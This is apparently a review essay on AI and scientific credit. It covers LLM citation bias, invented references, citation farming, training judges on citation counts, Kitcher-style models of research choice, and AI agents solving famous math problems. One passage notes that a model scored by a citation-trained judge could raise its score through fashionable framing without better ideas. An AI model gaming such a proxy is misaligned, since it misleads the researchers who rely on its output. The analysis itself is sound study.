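Liu and colleagues tested six models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They removed one citing sentence at a time and asked each model to write a replacement with the same number of references. When the new sentence supported a claim, the papers DeepSeek chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose, and GPT-5.1's had 3.6 times as many. The models were also less critical than people: only 11–17% of their sentences contrasted with the cited work, and giving GPT-5.1 web search made little difference.

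For contrasting citations, the models chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the test papers appeared after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have known the newest competing papers. But the pattern persisted when the team looked only at older cited works. The models had an advantage over people in that at most 1.6% of their citations went to the authors' own circle. They could help researchers discover work by strangers, though often strangers who are already well known.

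Published papers show a similar tendency. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at papers that contained invented references, which suggest that an LLM had also helped to choose the real ones. The real references favoured more prominent authors than the references in comparable papers did. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the people who wrote these papers had published less and may have known only the famous names themselves.

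Search tools help, but agents still miss many papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test in which seven research agents looked for 19 papers that experts had identified on one narrow topic, how a heart protein binds calcium. The best agent missed about half of them.

The search tool's ranking also affects which papers an agent finds. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (Ji, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes CiteAgent, a simulation in which LLMs play authors who discuss ideas, draft papers, search for earlier work and choose what to cite. In the standard version, the search tool found papers relevant to a query and showed the agent the 20 most cited. In a second version, it showed 20 chosen at random from 100 relevant papers. In a third, it ranked papers as usual but hid all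 citation information.

Random selection reduced citations to the most-cited papers, whichever of the three models played the authors. It also made citations less concentrated overall than hiding the counts did. The ranking therefore mattered more than the agents' own preference for famous work. All three models are old, but the result probably still applies, because an agent rarely cites a paper that its search tool doesn't show it. Designers of research agents could reduce the Matthew effect by not ranking search results by citations.

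### References to papers that do not exist

*GhostCite* (2026) found that 13 LLMs invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they were asked to supply. Authors catch some invented citations before publication. To estimate how many get through, Zhao and colleagues checked the titles of 111 million references against several databases. Some real references always fail to match, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase in failures since LLMs became widespread. They estimate that four large collections of preprints and journal articles gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In August 2025, invented references made up 0.27% of the total in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists.

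An audit in *The Lancet* found only 4,046 invented references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for August 2025 alone. The audit seems to have checked only references with an identifier, so it would have missed any invented references that lacked one. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors have started citing more real sources that the databases don't cover. Both studies show the problem growing fast. In the audit, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

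Conferences have the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports invented references in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1%. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with them at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed invented references at SIGCSE, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Papers with unverifiable references were far more common at Agents4Science, though some of those references may be real.

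Journals correct few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to publication and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Invented references also add to the Matthew effect. The real researchers they named had, on average, 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

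An invented reference can become an entry in a citation index. Google Scholar may list a work it cannot locate if other papers cite it, with a label showing that the entry comes only from citations. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) discusses a non-existent paper that collected 43 citations this way, and notes that such entries existed before LLMs. An author or research agent that looks up the title will find it in the index, apparently well cited, and may cite it too. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their estimate of invented references leaves out the most widely cited ones.

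A citation index can also credit a real paper with an invented reference. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac of a citation in a dental journal. He didn't recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of one of his preprints.

### Manufactured citations

People manipulated citation counts long before LLMs. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers spent less than half a day making six fake documents under an invented author's name. Each document cited 129 papers by the researchers' own group. After Google Scholar indexed the documents, the youngest members' citation rates rose sixfold.

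People buy such citations because employers look at citation counts. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, surveyed staff at ten leading universities. Most considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those took the numbers from Google Scholar. The team then invented a scientist, had an LLM write 20 papers under that name, and bought the scientist 50 citations from a company.

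*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,988 papers that five suspicious accounts had uploaded to ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. Many of the recent papers appeared to be LLM-written. The team found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists, and 224 of one author's 436 citations came from such groups. The team could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may look identical because the other references are missing. Being cited by a group also doesn't prove that an author paid for the citations.

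*A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, a Retraction Watch report, shows how hard it is to assign blame for fake citations. A data scientist found a reworded copy of her own preprint, credited to six nonexistent authors and with irrelevant references added. She and her colleagues found fifteen fake preprints on SSRN that cited the same conference paper. The researcher who gained most from these citations denied any involvement and said he had asked for the preprints' removal. SSRN has since removed all fifteen, but nobody has established who uploaded them. Someone could plant fake citations to make a rival look dishonest.

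Ibrahim and colleagues propose detecting purchased citations by their concentration. Their c²-index is the largest number n for which n papers each cite an author at least n times. Five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, while 99% of scientists with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less. The method works as long as sellers save effort by packing many citations into each paper. If an LLM can write new papers cheaply, a seller can put one citation in each of 500 papers, and the buyer's c²-index will be 1.

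The operator of a research agent could inflate its citation counts without buying citations. If the agent wrote 100 papers and each cited all the earlier ones, the papers would have 4,950 citations between them before anyone else had read them. Their h-index, a common measure of a researcher's output, would be 50, because 50 of the papers would have at least 50 citations each.

A citation count for AI-produced papers is therefore informative only if it excludes citations from the same operator and from papers that nobody has checked. Selective indexes already do some of this. Ibrahim and colleagues compared authors' citation counts in their peak year on Google Scholar and on Scopus, which includes only journals that a board has approved. Suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations on Scopus, but comparable ordinary authors had 43% fewer. This kind of filter is especially likely to remove legitimate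 citations in machine learning, where many researchers first share their work as preprints.

### Training a model on citation counts

Developers can also use citations to teach a model which research is worth doing. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call citations a "community verdict" and trained two models on them. From 2.1 million preprints, they formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other.

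The first model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of a pair of papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model produces several answers for each pair, and training makes those that beat the group's average more likely. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so a rare mistake affects training more than any single right answer does.

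The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

The most accurate Scientific Judge, based on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B, improved on every kind of pair. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

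| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. Three LLMs then compared the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas with those the same model produced before training, and preferred the trained model's 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues had an untrained judge provide the rewards, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues' experiment showed how much the ratings of AI-written ideas can fall once someone does.

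If citations partly follow fashion, a judge trained on them learns to predict fashion too. Suppose quality and fashion are independent and contribute equally to the difference in citations between two papers. A judge that predicted citations perfectly would then choose the better paper only 75% of the time. More training pairs wouldn't help, because they would contain the same mixture. If this judge scored a model's ideas, the model could raise its score by making them more fashionable without making them better.

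The judge's success at predicting online attention fits this worry, though good papers may also attract more attention. Tong and colleagues found that training still improved the judge's results by 8 to 12 points when the two papers had similar topics or came from the same researcher, so the judge hasn't only learned to favour popular topics or famous names. It could still favour fashionable framing. LLMs without this training may do the same, since Akella and colleagues found that LLM reviews tracked later citations better than they tracked human reviewers' scores.

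Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. In their training pairs, such a paper counts as the worse one if it hasn't yet been widely cited, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's results suggest this will happen most often to novel work. Using only papers at least fifteen years old would allow time for late recognition, but the judge would then learn what researchers valued before LLMs existed.

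## Why do rewards for credit decide which problems get studied?

An AI model trained on citation counts learns to propose ideas that earn citations. Researchers face a similar incentive, because acceptances and citations bring them jobs and funding. Since 1990, philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how researchers choose problems when they want credit as well as answers. In some of these models, the desire for credit spreads researchers usefully across different approaches, while in others it leads to weak methods, rushed papers or safe questions.

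### Sensible individuals, badly run community

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with an imagined case from eighteenth-century chemistry. The evidence slightly favours the phlogiston theory until one day an experiment by Lavoisier tips it slightly towards his new chemistry. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories at about the same time. Each has acted sensibly, but nobody is left working on the phlogiston theory, which still has a 49% chance of being right.

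The same problem can arise when scientists choose between methods. Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". X-ray crystallography gives each chemist a better chance of success than guessing with toy models, so they all use it. But in the story, only the toy models could have revealed the structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

A chemist can believe one theory while working on another, but Kitcher argues that if she cares only about reaching the truth herself, she has little reason to develop a theory she thinks is probably false. He argues that wanting a prize can give her a reason.

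### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. Method A has a 65% chance of being the workable one, and method B has a 35% chance. If a method works, each researcher using it has an independent 20% chance of success. When n researchers use A and the rest use B, the chance that someone solves the problem is:

0.65 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.35 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win the prize. So a researcher's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

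| Using A | Using B | Problem solved | Chance of the prize, each A user | Chance of the prize, each B user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.580 | 5.80% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.633 | 6.25% | 7.00% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 6.76% | 6.30% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.684 | 7.34% | 5.69% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.686 | 7.99% | 5.17% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.672 | 8.74% | 4.71% |

If all ten researchers use A, the first to switch to B raises her chance of the prize from 5.80% to 7.00%. A second who switches raises hers slightly, from 6.25% to 6.30%. A third would lower hers from 6.76% to 5.69%, and neither B user gains by going back, so eight researchers stay with A and two use B.

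Credit-seeking raises the chance of a solution from 0.580 to 0.667, close to the maximum of 0.686. It falls short because researchers consider only their own chances of getting credit. If a third person moved to B, the group's chance of a solution would rise by almost two percentage points, but that person's chance of getting credit would fall.

The benefit is larger in a bigger group. A hundred researchers who all used A could never have more than a 65% chance of success, because A might be the wrong method. If they all sought the prize, 65 would end up working on A and 35 on B, and someone would almost certainly succeed.

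### Why being first matters

The priority rule is the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, describes it as rewarding the first discoverer at the expense of everyone else, however close they were. He explains the rule, and scientific reward schemes generally, as a way to allocate resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

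In the example, the ten researchers are equally able, so those using the same method have equal chances of being first, and the priority rule produces the split of eight and two. If everyone who succeeded got full credit instead, a researcher's chance of credit would be 13% with A (0.65 × 0.2) and 7% with B (0.35 × 0.2), regardless of what the others did. All ten would then choose A. The priority rule leads some researchers to choose B because it lowers each person's chance of credit as more people use the same method.

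According to Strevens, giving credit only to the first discoverer works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. This is often true of a mathematical proof, but less so of an experiment, where a second success gives readers a reason to trust the first. Because the rule gives no credit for a second success, researchers have little reason to repeat each other's experiments.

The rule may also work less well in practice than in theory. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes the moment a scientist discloses a result from the community's later decision that it is correct and interesting. Rewards follow that decision, which, like citation, often comes latest for the most novel discoveries. A researcher who needs a job next year may therefore avoid B even if it offers the better chance of being first. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*,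 Rubin and Schneider (2020) question whether the rule is a fair and useful regulator at all. Pointing to how news of a discovery spreads through a community, they argue that the rule can put some researchers at a disadvantage.

### When nobody wants to go first

In the example, a single researcher can make a useful start on B, but Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people use them. Suppose there are 100 researchers, the chances are still 65% and 35%, and each method needs about 20 people to reach its full potential. By Kitcher's formula for this case, each researcher has a 0.65% chance of the prize if everyone uses A. A researcher who moved to B alone would have only a 0.25% chance, so nobody moves. If a laboratory of ten moved together, each member would have a 1.75% chance.

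Kitcher concludes that a laboratory director who can move a whole team may help a community escape an overcrowded method. Viola (2015) likewise argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as individual choices.

Researchers also need to know roughly how crowded each method is. If they can't see what others are doing, method A looks better to all ten. Kitcher assumes that they know the odds, and defends this as an idealisation of the ordinary sense that too many people are working on something. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examines ways the priority rule might fail to have its intended effect.

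### What happens if reviewers reject one method

If reviewers in the example of ten researchers never accepted work that uses B, a solution found with B would earn no credit. Both B users would return to A, and the chance of solving the problem would fall from 0.667 to 0.580. If B is the method that works, nobody would find the solution. Reviewers would have this effect without telling anyone which method to use, and they might never see a good paper that uses B, because nobody would have a reason to write one.

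A milder bias has nearly the same effect:

| Successful B papers that reviewers reject | Researchers using B | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.667 |
| One in ten | 1 | 0.633 |
| One in five | 0 | 0.580 |
| All | 0 | 0.580 |

With one rejection in five, the first person to try B would have a 5.6% chance of credit, compared with 5.8% for staying with A. So a bias that would be hard to detect in a conference's acceptance rates can remove a method from the field completely.

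If a success with B earned 50% more credit than a success with A, the stable split would be the best one, six and four. But reviewers would have to know which method deserved the bonus, and the right size for it depends on the odds of success.

### Selection for weak methods

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose only which method to use, not how carefully to use it, and everyone can recognise a correct answer. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) drop both assumptions in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* and find a much worse outcome.

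They simulate 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory detects a true effect 80% of the time and has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Careful work takes longer, so a laboratory starts a new study in a given time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Careful work also produces fewer false positives, which occur in 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e) of the tests of false hypotheses. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. The formulas give these averages:

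| Effort | False positive rate | True findings per 100 time steps | False findings per 100 time steps | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The laboratory with effort 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the one with effort 75. After each step, the simulation removes an old laboratory. It then picks ten laboratories at random and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, with small random changes. Over many steps, effort falls and false findings multiply because methods that produce more papers get copied more often. This happens without any laboratory cheating or deciding to work less carefully.

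Smaldino and McElreath then made conditions as favourable to replication as they could. Journals published every replication attempt, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful laboratories could earn more credit on average. But the simulation copied the laboratories with the highest totals, and these were some careless ones that had escaped detection by luck.

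"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" compiles 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, as evidence that something similar has happened. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects it averaged 24% and showed no sign of improvement over five decades, although methodologists complained throughout. The data fit the model but don't establish the cause, since researchers may also have misunderstood the statistics or lacked money for larger samples.

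This kind of selection also affects which problems scientists study. A hard question may take years to yield a publishable result, so people who study such questions may not get jobs when hiring depends on the number of papers. Smaldino and McElreath add that many scientists still do rigorous work, partly because careers also depend on quality and the esteem of colleagues.

*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) shows that the decline isn't inevitable. In its model, laboratories can use theory to choose between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to be correct than the other. High effort then evolves again, and false positives fall to a technical minimum even without replication. Which of the two models fits a field therefore depends partly on whether researchers there have theory good enough to identify the ideas worth testing.

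### Rushing to be first

The priority rule can also weaken research by making people hurry. The philosopher Remco Heesen argued in 2018 that science rewards speed and impact at the expense of reproducibility, and that a perfectly rational researcher who wants credit will therefore publish too soon.

Suppose a result has a 70% chance of being right. Another month of checking would raise this to 90%, but a rival has a 30% chance of publishing first during that month. If a result earns credit only when it is correct and published first, publishing now gives an expected credit of 0.70 and waiting gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The researcher publishes now, although readers would be better off with the more reliable result.

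ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes one remedy, the "scoop protection" offered by some publishers, including PLOS and eLife. It lets researchers publish findings identical to recently published ones within a set period. If coming second earned half the usual credit, waiting would be worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.765, and the researcher would do the extra checks.

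In Kitcher's model, however, scoop protection weakens the incentive to use B. The priority rule sends people there because latecomers on a crowded method get nothing. The more credit latecomers receive, the less reason researchers have to choose B, and with full credit all ten use A. Other reforms may also have unwanted effects. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a post about another model of priority races, warns that rewarding negative results can encourage lower-quality research.

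### Why researchers choose safe questions

Kitcher's prize-seekers care only about their average chance of winning. Real researchers also need a steady income. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a community that wants its members both to work hard and to take risks, but can see only their results. A failed project might mean that the researcher tried something bold, or that she did very little. The community therefore has to reward publishable results more than failures, which makes safe projects more attractive.

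In one numerical example, r is the chance that a project fails despite full effort, and a successful project has an average value of r. With full effort, average output is therefore r(1 − r). A project with a 20% risk yields 0.16 on average, while one with a 50% risk yields 0.25, the maximum. When the community sets rewards to suit its members, effort and risk-taking both fall, and output is only about 0.203, or 19% below the maximum.

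A planner who cared only about progress could reach 0.25 by giving far more credit to major discoveries, but researchers would be worse off because so many would end up with nothing. If the community could see effort, it could do better on both counts by giving the same reward to everyone who did the agreed work, whether or not they succeeded. Nobody would then need to avoid risk, and the community wouldn't have to know how risky each project was.

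The timing of review also matters because researchers can use results to overcome reviewers' doubts about a finished paper, but not about a proposal. Gross and Bergstrom argued in 2021 that reviewing proposals therefore discourages risky research. They see a similar difficulty with Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before the researchers carry it out. The agreement protects researchers if they find nothing, but they must first persuade reviewers who may share the field's usual opinions.

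Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) varied the risks and weaknesses described in mock evaluations of grant proposals. A proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. The reviewers knew no real money was at stake, so they might behave differently on an actual panel.

### Explorers and followers

The choice between A and B leaves out how researchers find new approaches. The philosopher Michael Weisberg describes a different kind of model, which he developed with Ryan Muldoon, on his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each point on an imaginary landscape is a research approach, and its height is how much one would learn from using it. Researchers don't know the landscape at the start and discover it by moving around.

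Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) compared independent researchers, who ignored one another's work, with two types who responded to it. Followers preferred approaches that others had already tried, while mavericks avoided them. A population of followers did worse than one of independent researchers, and a population of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, because the mavericks gave them new areas to build on.

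Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed these conclusions in 2015. They argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that errors in the earlier study had led Weisberg and Muldoon to claim an unproven benefit from dividing the labour. They also tested more complicated landscapes and concluded that learning from others is of doubtful benefit there. If a small change of approach can turn a good result into a useless one, a colleague's success is weak evidence that similar approaches will work.

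The dispute has not settled how many explorers a field needs, or whether it needs a mixture at all. It is also unclear how well rewards can create explorers. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) reports that herding is surprisingly hard to eliminate, and that paying researchers to take risks has a small but significant effect on a community's progress.

### Which assumptions apply to research agents

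In Smaldino and McElreath's model, selection requires only that methods differ, that the differences affect success, and that successful methods are passed on. None of these conditions requires a human researcher. A developer meets all three by trying several versions of a research agent, keeping the one whose papers score highest, and copying it. Copying software is also faster and more exact than teaching a student. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of authors and reviewers, where people and machines can adopt the same strategies and the more rewarding ones spread.

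The argument from career risk applies less well to AI agents. An agent has no salary to lose, and an operator who runs a thousand projects can accept many failures for a few large successes. Gross and Bergstrom's model centres on hidden effort, but an agent's effort need not be hidden, because the operator can read its logs. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about ten thousand agents in which the designer sets how much risk each lead agent takes. Lead agents submit proposals to compete for computing power, and their laboratories don't lose any for a negative result. Yet the automated judge that assesses boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues can't yet tell whether bold proposals are scarce or that judge is too harsh.

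Operators of AI agents may still have careers or companies to protect. If conferences judge operators by accepted papers, they have the same reasons as human researchers to choose safe projects, and will probably assign their agents such projects.

Agents also tend to be more alike than people. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of these models, finds that many of the benefits of dividing labour come from differences among researchers. Asaria and colleagues write that LLM agents start out similar even when they run on models from different developers, and that without institutions they duplicate work and herd.

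In the example of ten researchers, credit could fail entirely if the researchers were too similar, because the stable split depends on people switching one at a time. If ten copies of one agent all saw that A was crowded and moved to B, the chance of a solution would fall from 0.580 to 0.312, and then they might all move back. Choosing at random would solve much of this problem. If each copy independently chose B with probability 0.35, the average chance of a solution would be 0.669, slightly better than the credit-seekers' 0.667.

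An operator could do better still by assigning six agents to A and four to B, with no prize. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who has complete control of the scientific workforce and judges the merits of theories without error. Operators have nearly as much control over their agents, but they can misjudge theories. Asaria and colleagues oppose assigning research centrally, arguing that nobody knows in advance which questions will be productive. In their system, a person sets the budget and the broad aims, and the agents decide what to propose.

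Curiosity and stubbornness are harder to replace. Joseph Priestley kept working on phlogiston after almost every other chemist had given it up, and the geologist Alexander du Toit defended continental drift when physics seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thinks it was good for science that a few people persisted, and lists perseverance, personal investment and loyalty among the motives that can keep people working on a neglected idea. An agent trained only to get papers accepted would have no comparable reason to continue with a method that reviewers reject, unless its developer gave it one.

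## What is AI-produced science exploring, and who gets the credit?

Models of credit-seeking predict that researchers will crowd into some topics and neglect others, but they can't show how AI has affected that pattern. Hao, Xu and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

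Hao and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise whether a paper had used AI from its title and abstract. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods included older ones such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes. So in most of these papers, people did the research themselves and used AI to analyse data, and the papers are only indirect evidence about research agents.

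### More papers on fewer topics

Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Other differences were smaller:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years before a junior scientist first leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
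| Inequality of citations between papers (0 = equal, 1 = one paper gets all) | 0.754 | 0.690 |

The threefold difference in output could appear even if AI made no one more productive, because people who write many papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. Suppose nine in ten researchers write 2 papers each, the tenth writes 20, and one paper in a thousand happens to use AI. Researchers with at least one AI paper would then average about 11.4 papers and the rest 3.8, which is also a threefold gap. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so this effect probably isn't the whole explanation. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

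To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how far random batches of AI papers and of other papers spread in that space. The AI batches spread 4.63% less, and the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that groups were working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

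Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data best explained where AI work was concentrated, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact had almost no bearing. In Kitcher's model, crowding lowers each researcher's chance of a reward, which drives some of them to other methods. But AI papers received about twice as many citations a year as other papers, and with that reward researchers had little reason to switch.

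The 4.63% narrowing is modest, and it is a difference between AI papers and other papers. It doesn't show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics, and AI papers, at 0.75% of the total, could hardly have changed the overall range much. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may bring their points closer together even when their subjects differ. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another technique, such as a type of microscope, would show how much of the narrowing comes from shared vocabulary.

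Hao and colleagues have only preliminary results for the years since ChatGPT's release. Kusumegi and colleagues studied LLMs directly in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in 2025, using papers from three large preprint repositories. They found that researchers who adopted LLMs produced more papers, and that complex writing had become an unreliable sign of good research. They also found that LLM use led people to more varied earlier work. That is evidence against narrowing, though someone can read more widely and still work on the same problems as everyone else.

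### Good experiments on a given problem

According to the best current evidence, AI systems choose experiments well. If they chose badly, research agents would waste much of their speed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended machine learning tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for all participants, ran the experiments on a single graphics processor for at most 40 hours.

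Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each participant needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, so a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is more efficient across the whole range. The comparison was strict because it set the model's average over several runs against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts, who had no AI help. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

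The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the models have recently improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because a field could run every experiment efficiently and still study too few questions. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes the ability to pick interesting problems, but they supplied the problems themselves and chose ones with quick, checkable feedback. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of question, because its agents read one paper and decide what to test next.

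*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also offers some informal evidence of what agents do with more freedom. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that checking everything would take months. Much of the work seemed to them to be small advances, like most of what scientists produce. They had picked the fields themselves, and they did not compare the work's range of topics with that of human work.

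### Why companies aim at famous problems

In mathematics, reputation has visibly influenced which problems AI systems work on. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The agents proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A version of this problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

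OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, which is worth little compared with the publicity. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, companies are racing to solve the best-known open problems to show what their models can do. These problems make good demonstrations because experts have already tried and failed to solve them, so a company doesn't have to persuade anyone that they are hard. A proof checker can then settle whether the proof is valid, while no experiment in biology or chemistry can settle a result in this way.

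Mathematicians had seen the risk in this before the announcement. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that researchers may come to choose questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think they are important (Alper, Barany and colleagues, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 2026). This would resemble the natural sciences' move towards data-rich topics, except that mathematicians would favour questions with checkable proofs.

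Still, fame is a better guide to choosing problems than convenience. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems because mathematicians considered them important. OpenAI also went beyond famous problems, and later said that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics. Once a company has built a system to be the first to solve a famous problem, using it on obscure ones costs relatively little.

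The race also produced a dispute over priority. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had collaborated personally on related equations for about a year, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. They posted their results the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its system. Both efforts used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for rougher forces.

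In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge announced the proof on his personal website in four pages, along with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Because credit goes to whoever publishes first, he had no reason to wait and polish it.

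### What 25 Fields medallists objected to

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest (Tao and 24 other medallists, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accepted that LLMs can now solve major problems but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, calling this detrimental to mathematics and to the people who do it.

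The medallists' main argument is a case of Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could do it without developing new methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those methods, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists see this understanding as the goal and the solution as only "a tool and proxy". If a machine can supply solutions without the understanding, counting solutions no longer measures it.

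The medallists also complained that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or references to the work they rely on. This raises questions of plagiarism and leaves other people to work out what is new in a proof. The medallists doubt that ideas from AI will become part of mathematics unless people are willing to do that work. The Riemann proof, two months later, fits their description, since nobody can learn much from its 17 million lines of code until someone explains them.

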